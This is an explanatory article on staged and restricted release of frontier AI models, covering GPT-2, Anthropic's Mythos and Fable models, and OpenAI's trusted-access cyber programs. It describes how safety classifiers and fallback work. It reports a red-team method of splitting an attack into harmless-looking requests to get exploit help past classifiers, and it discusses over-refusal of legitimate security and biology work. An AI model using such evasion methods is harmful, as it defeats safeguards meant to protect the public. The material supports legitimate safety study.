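# Staged and restricted release of frontier AI models

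## What staged and restricted release mean

Staged release and restricted release are two ways for a developer to limit access to an AI model. In a staged release, the developer makes the model available to successively larger groups or in successively more capable versions. In a restricted release, only approved users get the model or some of its capabilities, and the restriction may or may not have a planned end date. Both differ from general availability, when any ordinary customer can use the model. Developers use them mainly for frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, when they fear that a few users could do serious harm.

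A staged release follows a schedule, while a restricted release sets rules about who may use what. Someone without access to a staged release only has to wait, but someone excluded by a restriction has to qualify. For example, a developer that gives everybody a small model in spring and a large one in autumn has staged its release without approving anyone. Reserving a feature for licensed hospitals indefinitely is a restriction without stages. The two often occur together, since a restriction with a planned end is also one stage of a longer release. If a developer promises wider access "later" without giving a date or condition, outsiders cannot tell whether the current restriction is a stage or a standing rule.

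### Who, when, which capabilities, which safeguards

A developer can vary four things about a release, including who gets access and when. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, the document that reports its tests, risks and safeguards, that it restricted access because of the model's large increase in capabilities. OpenAI staggered the release of its language model GPT-2, publishing four sizes over nine months of 2019.

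A developer can also hold back a single capability. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gives the example of Google's cloud service for analysing images, which could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and only for customers Google had approved. Another option is to vary the safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. To prevent misuse, the public model either refuses requests related to biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or passes them to a less capable model, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Passing a request to a less capable model is called fallback.

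Users can't always tell whether a model lacks a capability or a safeguard is blocking it. A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model has lost a capability, whatever the reason. The developer can loosen a safeguard for one customer and keep it in place for everyone else, but no customer can use a skill that the model was never trained to have.

### Hosted access and open weights

How much a developer can enforce restrictions on a model depends on where the model runs. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. With hosted access, the file stays on servers the developer controls, and users send requests and get answers back. With open weights, anyone can download the file, run it and alter it.

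Shevlane explains why this matters by treating a model, like other software, as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, cap the number of requests, block a user who breaks the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. When people run a downloaded copy, their requests never reach the developer, so it can't monitor their use or cut off their access.

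*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone who downloads a model can disable its safeguards and can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data, to give it dangerous skills it lacked. The paper also warns that "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize." If the developer later finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and a malicious user has good reason not to.

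Attempts to release downloadable models with partial restrictions have mostly gone badly. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive, but Shevlane notes that users could find substitute code online. If a developer shares the weights with only a few chosen people, any of them can pass the file on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access in 2022.

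Hosting a model does not guarantee control over its use either. Solaiman mentions users who share their login or screen with outsiders, and attacks that need only the ability to send queries. Users can also train a copycat model on the answers they collect. Hosted access makes it possible to monitor use and revoke access, but someone still has to do the monitoring well.

### The terms used for misuse

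Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use capabilities, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The standard examples are work on pathogens and on software flaws. Shevlane compares AI developers with laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories supply medical research but could in theory supply a weapon, so they have to screen orders. AI developers face an additional problem, because a user may be able to modify a model built only for harmless purposes so that it serves harmful ones.

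How worrying the danger is depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A model that repeats textbook material gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

The main automatic defence is a safety classifier, a separate system that scans requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden area. A harmless request that it blocks is a false positive. When real misuse is rare, false positives can far outnumber the harmful requests caught. Suppose 100 requests in every million are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. Many of the people it blocks will probably be specialists, because their ordinary questions most resemble the forbidden ones.

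A developer can vet applicants instead of judging each request by its wording. It checks who they are, where they work, what they intend to do and how they secure their systems, then gives those who pass a model that blocks fewer requests. Vetting provides facts that no classifier can infer from a request alone, but it takes time and paperwork and relies on approved users staying trustworthy.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

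The practice goes back to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first known case of a major research group citing safety as a reason to keep AI work secret.

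OpenAI did not claim that secrecy would hold. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and said that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Nor did it begin with a schedule. It promised only to discuss the strategy again after six months, and adopted the phrase "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recounts. The releases then went as follows. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them.)

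| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on the first six months, template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report |

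Alongside the public release schedule, OpenAI ran what would now count as a small restricted release. Four research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied the larger models before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the contract. A partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

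The Cornell group tested whether readers believed the text. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. A later survey rated the 355-million-parameter model 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The gain from the 774-million model to the full one was so small that OpenAI counted it as a reason to publish. The episode's best argument for staged release is that the company could measure what each increase in size added before it committed to the next.

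The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need 99.9 percent or better. It still released the full model on 5 November 2019, largely because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but nobody writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a skilled criminal group.

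By then outsiders had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, built a version and decided against publishing it after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released the weights of theirs, partly on safety grounds. They argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from similar models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training the 1.5-billion-parameter model at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that they had no previous experience with language models.

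From the first week, critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company had let reporters try GPT-2 while keeping the code from other researchers, and Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused it of using danger as clickbait. An essay carried by Zeus News made the more substantial criticism that GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that dozens of laboratories could soon match, so withholding one copy achieved nothing. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision slowed research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact." Others defended the decision, including Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI company Fast.ai, who thought OpenAI had done the right thing but explained it badly.

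The publicity charge is hard to settle, because a company can be sincerely worried and also enjoy the attention. The charge that the caution was premature has held up better. Jack Clark, one of the people responsible as OpenAI's policy director at the time, largely conceded it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly with far better, much later systems, and with less effect than he had expected. He regretted that OpenAI had not run an experiment to support each of its warnings. He also suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more replications, by people who wanted to prove the company wrong. By his rough estimate, training such a model cost a few hundred dollars by 2024.

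### The ideas that followed

While the episode was still going on, Solaiman and colleagues found that negotiating a separate contract with each partner was slow. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models under the same terms, as some genetics databases already did. They also noted that adding partners raised the risk of a leak. Two years later, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the partners, partly because a researcher who relies on the developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

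Shevlane then named the hosted approach "structured access", which he defined as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building another. His early example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered from 2020 only through its own servers and only to approved users. GPT-2 does not meet this definition because OpenAI had no control over what people did with the files it published. OpenAI had held back the larger files for a while, but a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless uses.

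Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access gives AI companies a great deal of power. He replies that open release does not share out that power, because it lets each user use the model as they like but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. To share the power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules under which companies grant access. That seems right, but in 2022 those arrangements were only proposals, and the companies were already making the decisions.

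In 2023 Solaiman, who had moved from OpenAI to the model-sharing company Hugging Face, described release options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More openness helps outside audit and research but makes misuse harder to control. Developers can separately require users to be approved for hosted, interface or downloadable access. Staged release is an awkward fit for the gradient because it describes a change over time, while the other levels describe a state. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as staged because of how it was first released, but notes that by 2023 it might count as downloadable.

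Seger and colleagues applied these ideas to open weights the same year. They accepted that open release had done far more good than harm up to then, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they argued that open release would do more harm than good for some models likely to appear soon, and that developers should not release the weights of those models, "at least not initially". The alternatives they recommended included staged release and structured access for researchers and auditors.

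For most of this period, developers tested a model, added safeguards and then sold it to everyone. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces that practice from GPT-3 onwards and explains why Anthropic departed from it in April 2026 by keeping Mythos Preview from the public. In 2019 OpenAI had feared what its model might make possible, whereas Anthropic could point to thousands of serious flaws that its model had already found in widely used software. People outside the company, including the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, had also noticed a sudden improvement in bug reports written with AI. Finding flaws is an unusually clear example of a dual-use skill, since defenders and attackers begin by looking for the same ones. A safeguard that blocked the search for everyone would have hindered defenders too, while a limited release gave them time to repair their software first. The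 old suspicion that developers withhold models for publicity also returned. The developer Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but added that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

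## Claude Mythos Preview and access for approved cyber defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It limited access to members of a new program, Project Glasswing, who would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), gives no end date for this restriction. Anthropic hoped to release later models of the same ability widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards on a weaker model first.

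### The evidence for the restriction

Anthropic's researchers had spent several weeks using the model to look for unknown flaws in real software. The oldest it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement. A flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger, though, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to use in an attack.

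*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits, meaning working attacks. Its ability to find old flaws might not have justified withholding it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They also described Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests a large uplift for non-experts, but it is an anecdote, not the result of a controlled trial. The work was also cheap, with about a thousand runs on OpenBSD costing less than $20,000 in total and turning up several dozen other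 findings.

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. The skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so any company that builds a model equally good at programming will probably find that it is similarly good at hacking.

Outsiders could check little of the evidence in April. Maintainers had yet to patch more than 99 percent of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, short codes computed from the unpublished reports. Anyone can use these later to confirm that Anthropic had the reports at the time and has not altered them, but not to confirm that a flaw is serious. The best independent check came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute found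 that the model improved on its predecessors, mainly in simulated attacks that take many steps, but noted that models had already been improving quickly.

### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them for the systems they maintain, which it described as a very large part of what attackers around the world can target. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate program. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

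On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the selection more fully than Anthropic had before. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and they had to be organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

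Those criteria make sense if the aim is to protect the most people while giving the fewest organisations access to a dangerous tool. But they don't include how much help an organisation needs, and a big software company will meet them more easily than a regional hospital. There were 200 members, but Anthropic estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

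### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported in its first update, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), that members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the 10,000 flaws members had repaired.

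Far more is public about the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic tracks them on a disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and a post on the security site Openwall (2026) preserves some of the May figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
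| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

(The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.)

A candidate is a possible flaw that the model has flagged. Anthropic passes candidates to outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, grade it and write a report for the maintainer. Some reports go out without this check, sometimes because the maintainer asked for them early. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94 percent of them real.

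It is less clear whether the flaws are as serious as the model rates them. In April, contractors working for Anthropic had agreed exactly with the model's grade in 89 percent of 198 reports. In May, reviewers checked 1,752 candidate flaws in open-source software that the model had graded high or critical, and rated only 62 percent of them high or critical. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had graded 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had given those grades to 51.3 percent. Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

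Garrity also found that Anthropic's own figures were inconsistent. Its dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had welcomed the discoveries but objected that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest instead of providing details. Anthropic responds that the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, so that users have time to update. This was a fair answer in June, when most of the reports were only weeks old, but it doesn't explain why one of Anthropic's counts was about half the other.

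### The argument for a head start

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to remove flaws before they ship their code. They compare the models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. Fuzzers are now standard defensive tools, although people once worried that they would help attackers. The transition is dangerous because much flawed software is already in use, and attackers could get the new tools before anyone has repaired it. Giving defenders the model early is meant to shorten that period. This will work only if defenders can patch flaws before attackers have equal tools, if they use that time to patch, and if the model does not leak.

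How long approved defenders keep their head start depends on other AI companies. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many of them would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, starting in December 2026, and might release them without adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which was close to Mythos Preview, in late April. The Decoder reports that both models far exceeded the AI Security Institute's forecast, which already assumed that cyber abilities would double every 4.7 months. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so attackers did not automatically get an equal tool. Still, Anthropic's technical lead seems to have lasted weeks, and since then the defenders' head start has depended mostly on how well AI companies' safeguards hold.

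Open-source maintainers have not kept up with the flaws Anthropic reports. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 flaws they already know about. Even if every patch had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, six in ten of those would still have been unpatched in November. The true number of patches is somewhat higher, because Anthropic acknowledges that it misses those released without a public notice, but users are protected only once they install them.

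The maintainers are often volunteers, and many were already struggling with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The scanning did not make these projects less safe, since Anthropic's knowing about an unpatched flaw does not make it more dangerous. But it helped them much less than one might expect from the number of flaws it found. Anthropic has partly acknowledged this. In June it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

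Companies that repair their own code have used the time much better. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These are mostly the members' own accounts, relayed by the model's supplier, but a software release is hard to fake. Business customers also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Those flaws were probably easier ones. Still, having staff who can change the code appears to matter at least as much as having the restricted model.

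According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

The assumption that access would not leak proved wrong on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and information from an earlier leak at another company also helped them get in. Anthropic said it was investigating. The model's existence had itself first become public through a data leak in March, according to Nolan.

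The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. Because the weights had not leaked, Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out. But two weeks is a long time for unauthorised users to have access to a model that the company had called too dangerous to sell. The group got in through a supplier, so vetting the members more carefully would not have stopped it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

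OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for defenders, on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It did so because its safeguards were getting in the way of honest security work. The company pointed out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) that a request to find flaws in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. Individuals who proved their identity ran into fewer blocks, and researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

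A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI extended its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse compiled software without the source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's much shorter list.

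The contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The main difference was that OpenAI's ordinary customers could use GPT-5.4 with safeguards, while Anthropic's could not use Mythos Preview.

OpenAI repeated the arrangement on 7 May with three levels of access, described in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer blocks, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. OpenAI still blocked their requests for help with stealing passwords, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber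 for authorised tests that imitate an attack. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

Defenders still complained of frequent refusals from several companies' models, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026). On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and published test results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) showing how often its models carried out advanced and potentially dangerous security requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5 percent of the time for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for those with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber did so 57.3 percent of the time, and its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, 95.0 percent.

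Blue access makes so little difference on this test because OpenAI has trained the model itself to refuse the riskiest work, and removing the external filters for Blue users doesn't change that. OpenAI had to train another model to get past those refusals. An approved user can therefore have a "less restricted" model that still refuses nearly all requests of a certain kind.

### The three tiers of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

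On 6 October, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by adding Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program and dividing access into three tiers. The program already lifted some safeguards on Anthropic's public models for security professionals. The terms below come from Anthropic's guide, *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
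|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and independent researchers | Organisations whose testers imitate attackers, either in-house or for clients | Organisations that need to run high-risk tests on critical systems |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attack tests and building the tools for them | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
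| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that its classifiers will sometimes block permitted work.

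Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations give their registration details, describe their security work and attest that they protect their accounts properly. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testing team must provide proof of its security program, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of the team's skill. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document a recent job. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of them together with the US government, and running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an applicant.

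Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for its clients needs separate permission, and the clients may receive finished results but may not prompt the models themselves. By default, Anthropic records what approved users do, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the hardest tier for newcomers to enter.

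Most of the vetting covers identity, competence and account security, which Anthropic can check from documents. The company cannot as easily confirm from outside whether a particular test is authorised, and for this it relies on the applicant's word and on monitoring afterwards.

### Marketing, large firms and foreign defenders

Nine days after the launch, The Economist's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) called exclusivity a powerful marketing tool. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first access list, and the board of one Asian lender had already summoned its chief executive to explain how the lender could get access. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

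The restriction clearly made the model more desirable, but the AI Security Institute's tests and Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger. The Economist's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* (2026), published a day earlier, recalled that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had defended withholding GPT-2 when he was OpenAI's research director. It acknowledged that this time he might be right.

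A more lasting objection is that Glasswing favoured companies that were already powerful. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and they could use Mythos Preview months before smaller competitors could apply for access. Anthropic responds that billions of people depend on its partners' software, so repairing it protects many who never use the model. This is a good reason to include Microsoft or the Linux Foundation, but a weaker one for giving some security vendors an advantage over others, especially once the program had run for several months.

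The October tiers partly address the objection, since independent researchers and small firms can now apply under published rules. Cost is also less of an obstacle. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments companies count to measure use) and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Vetted customers pay $8 for input and $40 for output on the current model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic).

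Foreign banks and public agencies had the strongest reason to complain in April. All eleven launch partners were American companies or organisations, although banks and governments everywhere run software with the same flaws. The June expansion partly corrected this. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, and Anthropic said it intended to extend the program much further geographically.

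Anthropic could not promise that on its own authority. Later in June, a US export-control directive suspended access to the successor model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access first to a set of US organisations. Foreign organisations can apply for the October tiers, but if a central bank in Asia wants Specialized Access to test its payment system, the US government will take part in the review.

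## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with two sets of safeguards

From April to June 2026, only approved organisations could use an Anthropic model as capable as Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic made a model that capable available to all customers as Claude Fable 5. It released the same trained model to approved users as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the two cost the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

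Approval to use the model without safeguards in one field does not extend to other fields. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for selected biologists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber ones. The name Mythos therefore covers more than one configuration of the model.

This design lets a company sell most of a model's capabilities and restrict only the dangerous ones. Someone who wants help with a contract or a database gets the full model without applying for access. But the design relies on software to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, usually with no information about who is asking.

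### From request to fallback

The fullest description of the process is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 and covers cybersecurity. First, a probe screens all traffic for conversations that seem related to cybersecurity. The probe is a simple detector that reads the model's internal calculations instead of the user's words. The conversations it selects go to a safety classifier, in this case a separate language model trained for the job. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Because the probe runs first, the slower classifier processes only part of the traffic.

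To train the cyber classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a safeguard. It then added attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because those make widespread abuse possible.

For biology, Anthropic trains the classifier on a written set of rules that it calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised these rules over several weeks. Staff rewrote them to spell out which harmless uses to allow and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Staff then used the rules to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested it. Other classifiers look for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities on a large scale by training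 a competing model on its answers.

When the system blocks a request, most interfaces fall back to a weaker model and show the user a notice. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5, while blocked cyber requests still went to Opus 4.8.

The fallback model also limits what an attacker can gain. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over that model. This holds only for requests the classifiers catch. Trajectory Labs, a firm hired to attack the safeguards, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. But in ten cases, its testers hid the target and overall aim from Fable by splitting an attack into pieces that each looked defensive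 or educational. Four of these attempts produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

An attack spread over many requests is hard to recognise from any one of them. Partly to look for such attacks, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers. After feedback from customers, it announced a replacement for this policy in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Companies would store the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves.

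### OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI described a similar system in late June, when it previewed GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the system's layers. A fast classifier scans every conversation for material related to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Sol and Terra have a second classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer. A separate reasoning model then checks the paused answer and either allows or withholds it. A user's behaviour can also trigger an automated review of their other conversations, and sometimes a manual review that ends in a suspension or ban.

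Both companies run a quick check on everything and a more careful one on whatever it flags. OpenAI's system withholds a blocked answer, whereas Anthropic's sends the question to a weaker model. OpenAI's account reviews are a sensible response to attacks that someone splits into harmless-looking parts, but they make mistakes more serious, because a chemist checking laboratory results might tolerate one refusal but would find it much harder to lose the account.

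### Why Anthropic launched with a broad block

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was concerned that well-resourced malicious actors would seek help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

Its main example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models had to predict how genetic changes would affect assembly of the virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this context, so the test is a warning sign but far from evidence that the model can design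 a pathogen.

Anthropic's policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In its formal assessment, the company judged that version 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

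Intent is hard to judge from a biology question. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a classifier that handled such cases better would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months, so it released the model with almost all biology blocked.

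That was a reasonable choice, and it hurt biologists less than it might seem, since a delay would also have left them with Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch.

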